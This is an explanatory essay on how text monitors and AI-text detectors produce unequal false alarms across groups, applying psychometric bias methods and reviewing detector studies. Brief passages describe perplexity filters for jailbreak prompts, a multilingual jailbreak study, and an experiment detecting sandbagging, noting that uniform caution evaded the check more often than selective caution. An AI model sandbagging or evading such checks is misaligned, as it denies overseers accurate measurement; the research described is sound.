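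Janga and Zhan found a large difference in false alarm rates between genres. They set one log-probability threshold to flag 5% of a mixture of 50-token human-written passages from Wikipedia, news articles and Amazon reviews. It flagged 13.2% of the Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of the news passages.

For AI-text detectors, a high rate in a small group can be unavoidable as long as the detector is to catch much AI text. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, shows this with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources of text give to any one set of possible texts. It is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources that never overlap. A detector works by flagging some set of texts, so its rate on a group's writing cannot differ from its rate on AI text by more than this distance:

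$$\text{group's false positive rate} \;\geq\; \text{share of AI text caught} \;-\; \text{total variation distance}.$$

In Garland's example, 10% of students have writing within a distance of 0.05 of AI output. A detector that catches 80% of AI text must then flag at least 75% of those students' own essays, yet the average false alarm rate across all students can be as low as 7.5%. Garland chose the numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the distances for real groups of students. The bound applies to every detector that judges each text on its own, whatever its threshold, but it is informative only for groups whose writing is very close to AI text.

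### Short texts

Mean surprisal is an average over tokens, so it varies more by chance in a short text than in a long one. If a monitor's average score stays the same at every length, a threshold set on long texts lies fewer standard deviations from the average for short texts, and the monitor flags more of them. Janga and Zhan derive the rate at $n$ tokens for a threshold set on texts of $n_0$ tokens:

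$$\mathrm{FPR}(n) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(z\sqrt{n/n_0}\right).$$

A threshold that flags 1% of harmless texts of 200 tokens would flag 5% at 100 tokens, 12% at 50 and 30% at 10.

One test of the effect used human-written passages cut to different lengths. The average Binoculars score did not change with length, as the formula requires. A threshold meant to flag 5% of the 200-token passages flagged 29.4% of the 10-token passages. The formula predicts 36%, and a normal curve fitted to the scores at each length predicts 29%.

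Plain mean surprisal, by contrast, rose on average as passages got shorter, from 3.46 at 200 tokens to 5.48 at 10. This is probably because a model has little context for the opening words of a text. The standard deviation also rose, from 0.42 to 1.37. Because short passages had higher average surprisal, a detector of predictable text with a threshold that flagged 5% of long passages flagged only 1% of the shortest.

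The same shift would be a serious problem for a filter that flags surprising text. With these means and standard deviations, and assuming normal distributions, a filter that flags 5% of 200-token passages would flag about 83% of 10-token passages. Janga and Zhan did not test such a filter, but the estimate suggests that people who send short messages could face far more false alarms than people who write at length, even if their style is otherwise the same.

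Other studies mostly found more false alarms on short texts, though the effect depends on the detector:

- Jung, Fuertes-Panizo and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection*, found higher false positive rates on short human-written texts when detectors shared one fixed threshold.
- In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), the trained detector RADAR flagged 61% of 50-word human texts at a threshold meant to flag 1%. Fast-DetectGPT, which uses a language model's probabilities, stayed at 1%, but the share of AI text it caught fell from 72% to 32%. Binoculars was stable at every length, contrary to what Janga and Zhan found.
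- Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tested detectors of AI-written Kazakh. One flagged 5.6% of 50-word human texts with a threshold set on full-length texts, and 1.5% with a threshold set on texts of matching length.
- In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, a detector flagged shorter posts more often even though all of them exceeded its recommended minimum of 1,000 characters.

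Longer texts can make the inequality worse, because they reduce chance variation while the difference between the groups' averages stays the same. That difference then becomes larger relative to the spread. If all the spread in the English essays were chance variation between tokens, essays four times as long would have half the standard deviation. A detector recalibrated to flag 5% of the longer essays by native speakers would then flag about 74% of those by second-language writers, up from 27%. The real increase would be smaller, because part of the spread comes from differences between writers and topics that remain in longer texts.

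### The worst window of a long text

If a filter checks a prompt in short stretches, or windows, and one high score is enough for a flag, it can catch a short string of nonsense inside a long, ordinary message. But a harmless text then has more chances to cross the threshold. If each window has a false positive rate $a$ and the windows are independent, a text with $m$ windows has a rate of

$$1-(1-a)^m.$$

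If the false alarm rate is 1% per window, a writer has a 9.6% chance of at least one false alarm over ten windows. For a writer in a group with a rate of 6.8% per window, the chance is 51%. These figures assume that the windows are independent, but windows from one writer tend to resemble each other, so the real increase would be smaller.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) compared scoring whole prompts with scoring windows of ten tokens, using five small models to calculate the perplexity of ordinary instructions. On average, scoring whole prompts flagged 6.29% of the instructions, and scoring windows flagged 8.87%. With one model the rate rose from 5.71% to 16.15%, while with another it fell from 4.35% to 2.48%. The researchers set a separate threshold for windows, equal to the highest perplexity of any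 window in a set of plainly worded harmful requests. A higher threshold of this kind can offset the extra chances of a false alarm that come from checking many windows.

NVIDIA's software module *nemoguardrails.library.jailbreak_detection.heuristics.checks* uses a simple version of the window rule, flagging a prompt if either its beginning or its end has too high a perplexity. A second check divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values, so it is more likely to flag long, predictable prompts. At a length of 1,000, a prompt with a perplexity of 20, typical of the native English essays, would score 50, while one with a perplexity of 12, typical of the second-language essays, would score 83.

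## Differential item functioning: telling a biased measure from a real group difference

If a monitor flags 3.5% of one group's texts and 11.3% of another's, more of the second group's texts may deserve a flag, or the monitor may flag that group more often even when its texts are no more harmful. Both can be true. Psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and other mental traits, has dealt with the same ambiguity in exams for decades. Its usual method also works for monitors if someone can judge the texts independently.

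### Impact and DIF

Suppose 70% of native English speakers and 50% of second-language speakers answer a mathematics question correctly. The second group may know less of the mathematics, in which case the question has measured a real difference. But if the question is a long story about baseball, some second-language speakers who know the mathematics may misread it. Psychometricians call the overall difference between groups *impact*. A difference between members of the two groups who have equal ability is *differential item functioning*, or DIF (an "item" is a test question). To separate the two, researchers need to "compare the comparable" (Dorans and Holland, 1992, *DIF Detection and Description*).

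Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis grew out of a long argument about fair tests. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in education and employment, researchers proposed many statistical definitions of a fair test. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, work on these definitions largely stopped after 1976, partly because the definitions conflicted and researchers could not agree on which to use. Research on the fairness of individual questions continued, and Suk and Han (2023), in *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, call DIF analysis an essential part of developing American tests such as the SAT and GRE.

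Hutchinson and Mitchell trace the definition to Scheuneman in 1979. A question is unbiased if people of the same ability have the same probability of answering it correctly, whichever group they belong to. With $\theta$ for ability, this means that at every value of $\theta$

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \theta, \text{focal group}) = P(\text{correct} \mid \theta, \text{reference group}).$$

If the two sides differ at some level of ability, the question has DIF. The DIF is uniform if the question favours the same group by the same amount at every level. It is non-uniform if the size or direction of the advantage changes with ability.

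Researchers can't observe $\theta$ directly, so before comparing groups they match people on another quantity, called the matching variable. This is usually the total score on the same test. They compare the groups among people who scored 30 out of 40, then among those who scored 31, and so on.

### From test questions to decisions

Suk and Han extend the idea to algorithms under the name *differential algorithmic functioning*, or DAF. A decision $D$ takes the place of the answer to a question, and a "fair attribute" $W$ takes the place of ability. The fair attribute is whatever may legitimately influence the decision. An algorithm has DAF if, at some value of $W$,

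$$P(D=1 \mid W, \text{focal group}) \neq P(D=1 \mid W, \text{reference group}).$$

For a misuse monitor, $D=1$ means a flag and $W$ could be how harmful the text is. For an AI-text detector, the natural choice of $W$ is whether a person or a machine wrote the text. $W$ is then the same for all human-written texts, so testing for DAF among them amounts to comparing the groups' false positive rates.

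Suk and Han tried the framework on an algorithm they had built to recommend which American kindergarten pupils should repeat the year. It used 60 variables on 11,532 children. They combined six test scores in reading, mathematics and general knowledge into a single score and used it as the fair attribute. They tried thresholds from 0.25 to 0.50, and the algorithm recommended holding back different shares of children by gender, race, ethnicity and poverty at every threshold. Among children with similar scores, differences by gender, race and ethnicity remained at thresholds up to 0.40 but were no longer statistically significant above that. The results for poverty depended on which statistical test they used.

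They conclude that a threshold above 0.4 can make the algorithm free of DAF. This conclusion may be too generous, because a stricter threshold holds back fewer children, and a real difference is harder to detect with fewer cases.

An algorithm can also pass this check for each characteristic separately but fail it for a combination. *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making Using Intersectional Differential Algorithmic Functioning* (Suk and Han, 2024) gives the example of an algorithm that is fair by gender and fair by race but puts Black girls at a disadvantage. Suk and Han call this *interactive DAF*, meaning that the effect of one characteristic depends on another, even after matching. A text monitor could have the same problem with, say, second-language writers who send short messages.

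### A monitor with texts matched on severity

Suppose a company uses a monitor to screen messages to its chatbot. Reviewers who cannot see the monitor's flags grade a sample of messages as benign, borderline or harmful. The numbers below are invented.

| Severity | Reference group: texts | Flagged | Focal group: texts | Flagged | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 9,000 | 90 (1%) | 800 | 24 (3%) | 3.1 |
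| Borderline | 900 | 180 (20%) | 180 | 72 (40%) | 2.7 |
| Harmful | 100 | 80 (80%) | 20 | 17 (85%) | 1.4 |
| All | 10,000 | 350 (3.5%) | 1,000 | 113 (11.3%) | 3.5 |

The odds of a flag are the number of flagged texts divided by the number of unflagged texts. The odds ratio is the focal group's odds divided by the reference group's, so a ratio of 1 means the monitor flags both groups at the same odds.

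The overall gap is 7.8 percentage points. Some of it arises because 20% of the focal group's texts are borderline or harmful, against 10% of the reference group's. To find out how much, the company can apply the reference group's flag rates at each level of severity to the focal group's texts. At those rates, the monitor would have flagged 8 benign, 36 borderline and 16 harmful texts out of 1,000, or 6.0%. The mix of texts therefore accounts for 2.5 points of the gap, and unequal treatment of texts at the same level of severity accounts for the other 5.3.

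The 5.3 points are what psychometricians call a standardized difference. It is the gap in flag rates at each severity level, weighted by the focal group's share of texts at that level:

$$0.80 \times 2 + 0.18 \times 20 + 0.02 \times 5 = 5.3.$$

Borderline texts contribute 3.6 of the 5.3 points, although they make up only 18% of the focal group's texts. The number of points attributed to unequal treatment depends on which group's mix of texts supplies the weights. If the company instead applied the focal group's flag rates to the reference group's mix, the rate would be 7.15%, and unequal treatment would account for only 3.65 points. The focal group's weights are better for measuring how many extra flags that group received.

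#### The Mantel-Haenszel test

Such a gap could be due to chance, so the company needs a significance test. According to Dorans and Holland, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which develops American examinations, describes DIF with the standardized difference and detects it with the Mantel-Haenszel procedure. *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) had explained how to use this procedure on test questions.

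The test starts with a two-by-two table for each severity level, showing flagged and unflagged texts in each group. If group made no difference, each group's share of the flags at a given level would match its share of the texts. The focal group wrote 800 of the 9,800 benign texts, and the monitor flagged 114 benign texts in all, so the group's expected number of flags is $114 \times 800 / 9{,}800 = 9.3$. The expected numbers for borderline and harmful texts are 42.0 and 16.2, which brings the total to 67.5, but the focal group received 113 flags. The expected total exceeds the earlier 60 because the pooled rates include the focal group's own flags.

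The test subtracts a correction of 0.5 from the gap between 113 and 67.5, squares the result, and divides by 37.9, the variance expected by chance. This gives about 53. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so it is a very unlikely explanation for the gap.

The procedure also combines the three odds ratios into one. At each level, multiply the focal group's flagged texts by the reference group's unflagged texts and divide by the total number of texts. Add up the results, then divide by the same sum with "flagged" and "unflagged" exchanged:

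$$\alpha = \frac{21.82 + 48.00 + 2.83}{7.13 + 18.00 + 2.00} \approx 2.7.$$

At equal severity, the odds of a flag are about 2.7 times as high for the focal group as for the reference group, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.0 to 3.5. Without matching on severity, the odds ratio was 3.5.

#### Size categories

With enough data even a trivial difference is statistically significant, and an organisation that tests hundreds of questions will get some flags by chance. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* points out that when a test flags only about 5% of questions for DIF, a sizeable proportion of those flags may be false alarms. ETS therefore also classifies DIF by size, first converting the odds ratio to another scale:

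$$\Delta = 2.35 \times |\ln \alpha|.$$

- Category A (negligible): $\Delta$ is below 1.0 or not significantly different from zero.
- Category B (moderate): everything between A and C.
- Category C (large): $\Delta$ is at least 1.5 and significantly above 1.0.

The cut-offs correspond to odds ratios of about 1.5 and 1.9. The invented monitor's $\Delta$ of 2.3 puts it clearly in category C. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, examined how strict such flagging rules should be, but they apply to exam questions, where large effects are unusual.

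The ETS categories may be less useful for AI systems. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 chatbot configurations on 315 jailbreak prompts in ten languages, treating chatbots as test-takers, prompts as questions and languages as groups. Almost every prompt fell into category C, because differences between languages were much larger than those ETS designed its cut-offs for. About a third of the Mantel-Haenszel calculations failed because some of the matched tables had too few cases. For a monitor, the excess in percentage points at each severity level is therefore more informative than a category letter.

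#### Logistic regression

The Mantel-Haenszel test can miss non-uniform DIF. Suppose another monitor flags 20% of the reference group's milder texts and 30% of the focal group's, but 80% of the reference group's more serious texts and 70% of the focal group's. If each group has the same number of texts at both levels, the common odds ratio is exactly 1. The monitor would pass the test even though it raises more false alarms about the focal group and also misses more of that group's harmful texts.

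Logistic regression can detect this pattern. It models the log-odds of a flag as

$$\ln \frac{P(D=1)}{1-P(D=1)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 W + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 W G,$$

where $G$ is 1 for the focal group and 0 for the reference group. The analyst first tests whether $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ are both zero, in which case there is no sign of DIF. If $\beta_3$ differs from zero, the effect of group changes with severity and the DIF is non-uniform. If only $\beta_2$ differs from zero, the DIF is uniform and $e^{\beta_2}$ is the odds ratio.

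In the severity example, the data are compatible with a constant odds ratio near 2.7. The estimated odds ratio falls from 3.1 for benign texts to 1.4 for harmful ones, which looks like non-uniform differential item functioning, but the focal group has only 20 harmful texts, of which the monitor missed three. A test of whether the three odds ratios are equal gives a p-value of about 0.55.

The regression can show DIF where there is none if $W$ is a number and the log-odds do not rise with it in a straight line. Suk and Han suggest a third test that avoids this problem. A flexible machine-learning model predicts each decision from $W$ alone, and the analyst then compares the prediction errors of the two groups. The Mantel-Haenszel test also avoids assuming a straight line, because it groups texts by severity.

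### Fairness criteria that conflict

Machine-learning researchers have several definitions of fairness that resemble the absence of DAF. Suk and Han review four:

- *Statistical parity* requires the same flag rate in each group.
- *Conditional statistical parity* requires the same flag rate among texts with the same legitimate risk factors. This is the absence of DAF, if those risk factors are the fair attribute.
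- *Separation*, or equal error rates, requires the same flag rate among harmless texts and the same flag rate among harmful texts.
- *Sufficiency* requires that the same share of flagged texts be harmful in each group, and the same share of unflagged ones.

Separation is also a matched comparison, but it matches on the true outcome, so an analyst can test it with the same methods by using "harmful or not" as the matching variable. The difference matters when texts within one outcome vary in severity. Suppose the company repairs its monitor so that the focal group gets the reference group's flag rate at each of the three levels. If it counts borderline texts as harmless, the results are:

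| After the repair | Reference group | Focal group |
|---|---|---|
| All texts flagged | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| Harmless texts flagged | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| Harmful texts flagged | 80% | 80% |
| Flagged texts that are harmful | 23% | 27% |

The repaired monitor has no DAF but violates the other three criteria. Its false positive rate is still higher for the focal group because more of that group's harmless texts are borderline. The company could equalise the false positive rates with this mix of texts only by flagging the focal group's texts less often than equally severe texts by the reference group.

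Equal error rates also conflict with sufficiency. Let $b$ be the share of a group's texts that are harmful, $t$ the share of harmful texts that the monitor catches and $f$ its false positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{t\,b}{t\,b + f(1-b)}.$$

Suppose a monitor catches the same share of harmful texts ($t$) and falsely flags the same share of harmless texts ($f$) in both groups. If the groups differ in the share of texts that are harmful ($b$), the share of flags that are correct must also differ, unless the monitor never raises a false alarm or never catches anything. For example, with $t$ at 80% and $f$ at 1%, 45% of flags are correct in a group where 1% of texts are harmful, and 62% are correct in a group where 2% are harmful.

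Psychometricians found a version of this conflict decades ago. Hutchinson and Mitchell recount that in 1971 Darlington rewrote several definitions of a fair test as limits on the correlation between group membership and test score. Suppose true performance has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with test score. For the test's predictions to be equally accurate for both groups, test score must have a correlation of 0.4 with group membership, but for equal performers to get equal scores, that correlation must be 0.1. Darlington showed that a test can meet both requirements only if it predicts performance perfectly or performance is unrelated to group.

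So there can be no general rule that a fair monitor must satisfy every criterion. A matched comparison is the right way to test whether a monitor treats equally severe texts unequally. The plain false positive rate measures how often the monitor flags harmless writers in each group, whatever the reason. A company that reports only the matched figure could overlook frequent false alarms in a group whose members often write about sensitive subjects for innocent reasons.

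### When the matching variable is itself biased

A DIF analysis depends on how well the matching variable measures what it should. If the variable leaves out something relevant, a fair measure can appear biased. The ETS primer on DIF gives the example of a mathematics test with many algebra questions and only a few geometry questions. People with the same total score are roughly equal in algebra but perhaps not in geometry, so a fair geometry question may show DIF. For this reason, ETS warns that DIF "is NOT synonymous with bias".

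Random errors in the matching variable can have a similar effect. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of benign texts and 20% of borderline ones in both groups, but reviewers mislabel one in ten borderline texts as benign. The focal group in the example above has proportionally more borderline texts, so a larger share of its texts labeled benign are actually borderline. The monitor therefore flags 1.4% of the focal group's texts labeled benign and 1.2% of the reference group's, although it is not biased.

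A matching variable biased against the same group as the monitor has the opposite effect and hides bias. Suppose 100 of the focal group's 180 "borderline" texts were really benign, because reviewers found some of the group's dialect threatening, and the monitor flagged 40 of those 100. With correct labels, the focal group would have 900 benign texts with 64 flags, 80 borderline texts with 32 and 20 harmful texts with 17. At the reference group's rates, it would have received 41 flags instead of 113. Unequal treatment would then account for 7.2 points of the gap instead of 5.3, and the common odds ratio would be 4.6 instead of 2.7.

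Labelling errors can even hide the bias from an audit completely. Suppose all 1,000 texts from a group are benign, but reviewers label 200 of them borderline. The monitor has learned from labels by similar reviewers and flags 1% of the texts they call benign and 20% of those they call borderline, just as it does for the reference group. It therefore flags 48 of the 1,000 texts, nearly five times the 10 it would flag at the 1% rate for benign texts. Yet the two groups' flag rates match at each labelled level, and the odds ratio is 1. This risk is greatest for trained safety classifiers, because the same kind of human judgement can supply both the training examples and the audit labels. *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias* lists differences between groups in the "ground truth" among the possible sources of bias.

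Even more simply, a likelihood-based monitor can pass if the auditor matches texts on mean surprisal. Flag rates will then be identical across groups, because texts with the same score get the same decision. The English essay detector in the previous section would pass this way, even though it would flag 27% of second-language essays and 5% of native ones. The auditor must therefore match texts on what the monitor is supposed to detect, such as machine authorship or harm, rather than on the feature the monitor uses as a sign of it.

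Even a well-matched comparison doesn't show what caused a difference. Zhang and colleagues found that some jailbreak prompts with very high DIF were bad translations, including one in which "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in DIF. When native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme DIF, they found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) proposes formal methods for attributing DIF to particular causes and applies them to questions from the SAT and New York's Regents exams.

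### Purification and anchor items

In an exam, the matching variable is usually the total score, which includes any biased questions. One remedy, called purification, is to test every question for DIF, recalculate everyone's total without the questions that show it, and test all the questions again. The analyst repeats this until the same questions show DIF twice in a row. Another remedy is to match people only on anchor items, which are questions that appear to work the same way in every group.

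Both remedies need enough fair questions to start from. Suppose every question on a 40-question test is harder for second-language speakers than for equally able native speakers, by the same amount. This lowers the second-language speakers' totals, so matching on the total pairs them with less able native speakers. No question then stands out, and the bias looks like a real difference in ability that only evidence from outside the test could show to be bias.

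*Differential Item Functioning*, a tutorial that uses a 31-question mathematics test, explains that DIF in opposite directions can partly or fully cancel out in the total score. The total may then be a sound matching variable even though some questions are biased.

The total score can be an imperfect basis for matching even when no question is biased. *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?* (Zwick, 1989) discusses a proof by Holland and Thayer that matching on an observed score is safe under the Rasch model, which assumes that every question separates strong from weak test-takers equally well. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) rejected this assumption for all eight AI safety benchmarks it analysed. Within each benchmark, some questions separated models about ten times as sharply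 as others.

Ordinary purification left Zhang and colleagues with no anchors in their real data, because almost no prompt behaved the same way in all ten languages. They instead chose the 40 prompts with the least DIF on average, and tested this method on simulated data in which they knew which prompts had DIF. The table shows the share of the 40 chosen anchors that had DIF and should not have been chosen.

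| Prompts with DIF | DIF equally in both directions | DIF all in one direction | Anchors chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% | about 10% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8% | about 25% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 34% | about 40% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 60% | about 50% |

When the DIF went in both directions, the method chose good anchors even if half the prompts had DIF. When it all went in one direction, the method did little better than chance with 40% of prompts affected and worse than chance with 50%. When half the prompts are biased, you can't tell from the data which half is fair.

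In a third set of simulations, the researchers used the pattern of DIF they had estimated from the real data. When half the prompts had DIF, 27% of the anchors were wrong. They regard this only as a consistency check, because the estimated pattern depended on their choice of anchors.

For text monitors, the one-sided case is more worrying. If a small vocabulary makes a writer's text more predictable, it does so in nearly every sentence, so comparing one part of the text with the rest would not reveal the problem. An auditor who builds a severity score from several reviewers or grading questions could purify it by dropping any whose results for one group differ from the others'. But if all the reviewers share a prejudice, the purified score will still reflect it. The remedy is to get labels from people less likely to share that prejudice.

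### Person-fit statistics

Psychometricians also use a likelihood-based alarm, the person-fit statistic, which measures how improbable a person's pattern of answers is given their estimated ability. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) lists uses such as detecting fraud in educational tests and careless answers in surveys. Like a surprising-text filter, a person-fit check flags low likelihoods, which may come from misconduct or from an honest person who differs from most of the calibration sample.

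The best-known version is $l_z$. A statistical model first gives the probability $P_j$ that a person of this ability answers question $j$ correctly. If $x_j$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the log-likelihood of the whole pattern is

$$\ell = \sum_j \left[ x_j \ln P_j + (1-x_j)\ln(1-P_j) \right].$$

The statistic $l_z$ is the log-likelihood of a person's responses minus the value expected for someone of their ability, divided by the standard deviation. A strongly negative $l_z$ means the pattern of responses is improbable.

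For example, suppose a person has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 of answering four questions correctly. The expected log-likelihood is −1.65 and the standard deviation 1.22. Someone who gets the two easy questions right and the two hard ones wrong has a log-likelihood of −0.66 and an $l_z$ of 0.8. Someone who does the reverse has the same total score but a log-likelihood of −7.82 and an $l_z$ of −5.1. The second person might have copied answers to the hard questions.

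Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied $l_z$ to language models to look for sandbagging, which means deliberately behaving differently in a test. The "questions" were 196 harmful requests, and a refusal counted as correct. They told some models that they were under evaluation and should be extremely cautious, either throughout or only on certain requests. The statistic flagged 80% to 100% of the runs in which a model was cautious selectively, but only 35% of those in which it was cautious throughout, because uniform caution looks like the normal behaviour of a stricter model.

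#### How person-fit statistics could misfire by group

DIF can give honest people improbable answer patterns, and so cause false alarms, even when it cancels out in the total score. Suppose a 40-question test has ten questions at each of the four probabilities above and a cut-off that flags 5% of the reference group. If the easiest questions are wordy and the hardest use mainly symbols, a focal group of second-language speakers might answer 80% of the easiest correctly instead of 90%, and 20% of the hardest instead of 10%. Their average total is still 20 out of 40, so comparing average totals would show no difference between the groups. But their average $l_z$ falls to −1.1, and with a normal approximation the statistic would flag about 34% of them.

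This calculation shows how a person-fit test could put a group at a disadvantage, but it is not evidence that real tests do. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not provide that evidence either. They set their cut-off to flag 10% of 171 ordinary models, and their main results do not give separate rates for different developers or model families. The 10% is an average over all 171 models, so the rate for one family could be far higher or lower.

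The overall false-alarm rate can also be wrong. *Simplicity Above Elegance* cites a 2001 proof by Snijders that $l_z$ does not follow a standard normal distribution when researchers estimate ability from the test, as they almost always must, so a cut-off of −1.645 will not flag exactly 5% of honest test-takers. Corrected versions of $l_z$ address this error, but they still assume that each question is equally hard for people of equal ability in every group.

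## AI-text detectors: who is wrongly flagged

The claim that AI-text detectors are biased against second-language writers comes largely from one small study. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven widely used detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones. The figures below come from the preprint, which gives 61.2% and 5.2%.

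Of the 91 TOEFL essays, all seven detectors flagged the same 18 as AI-generated, and at least one detector flagged 89.

The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, as we would expect if the detectors were reacting to predictable wording. In the same study's vocabulary experiment, described earlier, richer wording cut the average share of TOEFL essays flagged from 61.2% to 11.8%, and simpler wording raised the share of American essays flagged from 5.2% to 56.7%.

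The rates moved in opposite directions, so the wording must have mattered. But ChatGPT may have changed grammar and sentence structure along with vocabulary, so the experiment does not show that vocabulary was the cause. Once ChatGPT has rewritten an essay, a flag is also no longer clearly a mistake.

### Problems with the original comparison

The two groups also differ in age and in their reasons for writing, and they wrote on different topics. These differences are a more serious weakness than the small sample. With 91 essays, sampling error could move a single detector's rate by about 10 percentage points either way, but the gap was 56 points. The TOEFL essays came from a public forum, where people may have posted essays that were unusually good or that followed a template.

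The gap is also larger than the essays' average predictability would suggest. The earlier calculation, based on the essays' mean surprisal, implies that a detector that flags 5% of the American essays should flag about 27% of the TOEFL ones. The seven detectors flagged more than twice that share. They may have used models that separated the two groups more sharply than Llama 3.2 1B does, or other features of the essays may have affected the results. Liang and colleagues note that most of the seven relied on GPT-2 and that the detectors they studied included trained classifiers as well as perplexity-based methods.

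A second comparison in the same study matched the writers better. It covered 1,574 papers accepted by ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell before the release of ChatGPT. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity than the others, even among papers with similar review scores. This makes age and genre less likely explanations, but a p-value of about 0.03 with so many papers suggests that the difference is small. The comparison also measured perplexity, not how often detectors flagged the abstracts, and an author's country is only a rough guide to their first language.

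### Detectors of Czech text

Al Ali and colleagues tested whether the bias appears in Czech, where second-language essays are less predictable than native ones. They trained two detectors, one based on word counts and one on RobeCzech, a Czech language model. They also tested Plagramme, a commercial product whose method is not public. Humans wrote every text in the table, so any flag is a false alarm.

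| Writers | Word counts | RobeCzech | Plagramme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-language writers | 8.7% | 32.6% | 2.0% |
| Native pupils | 6.2% | 37.7% | 1.0% |
| Proficient second-language writers | 24.1% | 75.9% | 0.0% |
| Native pupils aged 16 to 18 | 24.1% | 66.2% | 3.5% |
| Thesis abstracts, 2020–2021 | 80.2% | 35.0% | 4.0% |

Only RobeCzech showed a statistically significant gap between native and second-language writers, and it wrongly flagged the second-language writers less often (32.6% against 37.7%). The essays in the two larger groups were similar in length, but the writers were not matched on age or topic. Plagramme was tested on at most 100 texts per group, so the test could have missed a real gap of about four percentage points. The word-count detector treated the two groups alike but flagged 80% of the thesis abstracts, which makes it unusable on that genre.

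An earlier version of the RobeCzech detector seemed biased against second-language writers, flagging 48% of their essays and 28% of native ones. The researchers then noticed that the native pupils' files contained non-breaking spaces, a formatting character found in none of the other collections. When they replaced these with ordinary spaces, the native rate rose to 58%. The apparent bias had come from how the files were prepared.

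None of the three detectors depended much on predictability. Within human texts and within machine texts, the average correlation between their scores and mean surprisal was no stronger than 0.2. The study shows that detectors can work without perplexity, but it does not test how a perplexity-based detector would treat Czech writers. By the earlier calculation, such a detector would flag native writers more often.

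Plagramme also handles English, so the researchers ran it on the 2023 essays. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The TOEFL figure is clearly better than the 2023 average of 61.3% and the best detector's 48% that year, but the gap between the two groups is still large. Low perplexity does not seem to be the reason, because the correlation between Plagramme's scores and mean surprisal was close to zero. The essays have been available to researchers since 2023, and if Plagramme's developers used them in training, its false positive rate on new essays of the same kind could be higher.

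### The same manuscript before and after editing

Comparing a document with an edited version of itself keeps the writer and topic the same. *Style as a Confound* did this with 135,389 documents by second-language writers of English, most of them academic manuscripts or admissions essays. The documents came from a professional editing service, and one of the researchers works for the editing company Wordvice. The team ran 13 openly available detectors on each document before and after a native speaker edited it. The table gives the share flagged among documents from 2018 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT.

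| Detector | Scores likelihood | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Yes | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Yes | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | Yes | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Binoculars | Yes | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa (trained to recognise GPT-2 text) | No | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | No | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| MAGE | No | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The paper's appendix gives somewhat different rates for the same years, such as 21.9% and 8.9% for MAGE, but the larger changes go in the same direction.

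Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ flagged more of these writers' documents after a native speaker edited them, although editing might have been expected to help if the original English looked machine-made because it was too predictable. Scores from the simplest likelihood measures also moved towards "AI", but their false positive rates were already too high to rise much. Among the trained classifiers, MAGE flagged less than half as many documents as before, RADAR slightly fewer and RoBERTa slightly more.

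The apparent conflict with the 2023 experiment, in which richer vocabulary made second-language essays look more human, may come from a difference in the kind of revision. The professional editors corrected and smoothed the text without making its vocabulary noticeably richer. In a sample of 6,000 documents, distinct words as a share of all words rose from 0.407 to 0.412. As with the Czech essays, removing errors and adding unusual words move the score in opposite directions. This explanation is tentative, since the amount of editing accounted for at most 4% of the variation in how scores changed.

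The absolute rates in the table are a poor guide to how these detectors perform in practice. The researchers converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, without calibrating each detector. For the log-likelihood detector, this meant flagging any text with a mean surprisal below 5. All the groups of human essays described earlier averaged less than 3.5, though measured with a different model, so a rate near 100% is unsurprising.

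The study shows that paying for a human editor does not reliably prevent a false accusation. It had no comparison group of native speakers, so it cannot show whether detectors wrongly flag second-language researchers more often.

### Essays on the same exam questions

Standardised exams make it easier to compare groups of writers fairly, because all candidates answer set questions under supervision and within a fixed time. The exam board also has many genuine answers on which to calibrate a detector. Jiang, a research scientist at ETS, and three co-authors (2024) trained detectors to recognise ChatGPT essays in the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. The detectors were close to 100% accurate, and they found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers.

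The study's detector also used perplexity, so a detector that draws on likelihood need not be unfair. But its developers could train and test it on answers to the same exam, which isn't possible for a general-purpose product. A university that buys a detector for all kinds of coursework cannot assume it will get the same result.

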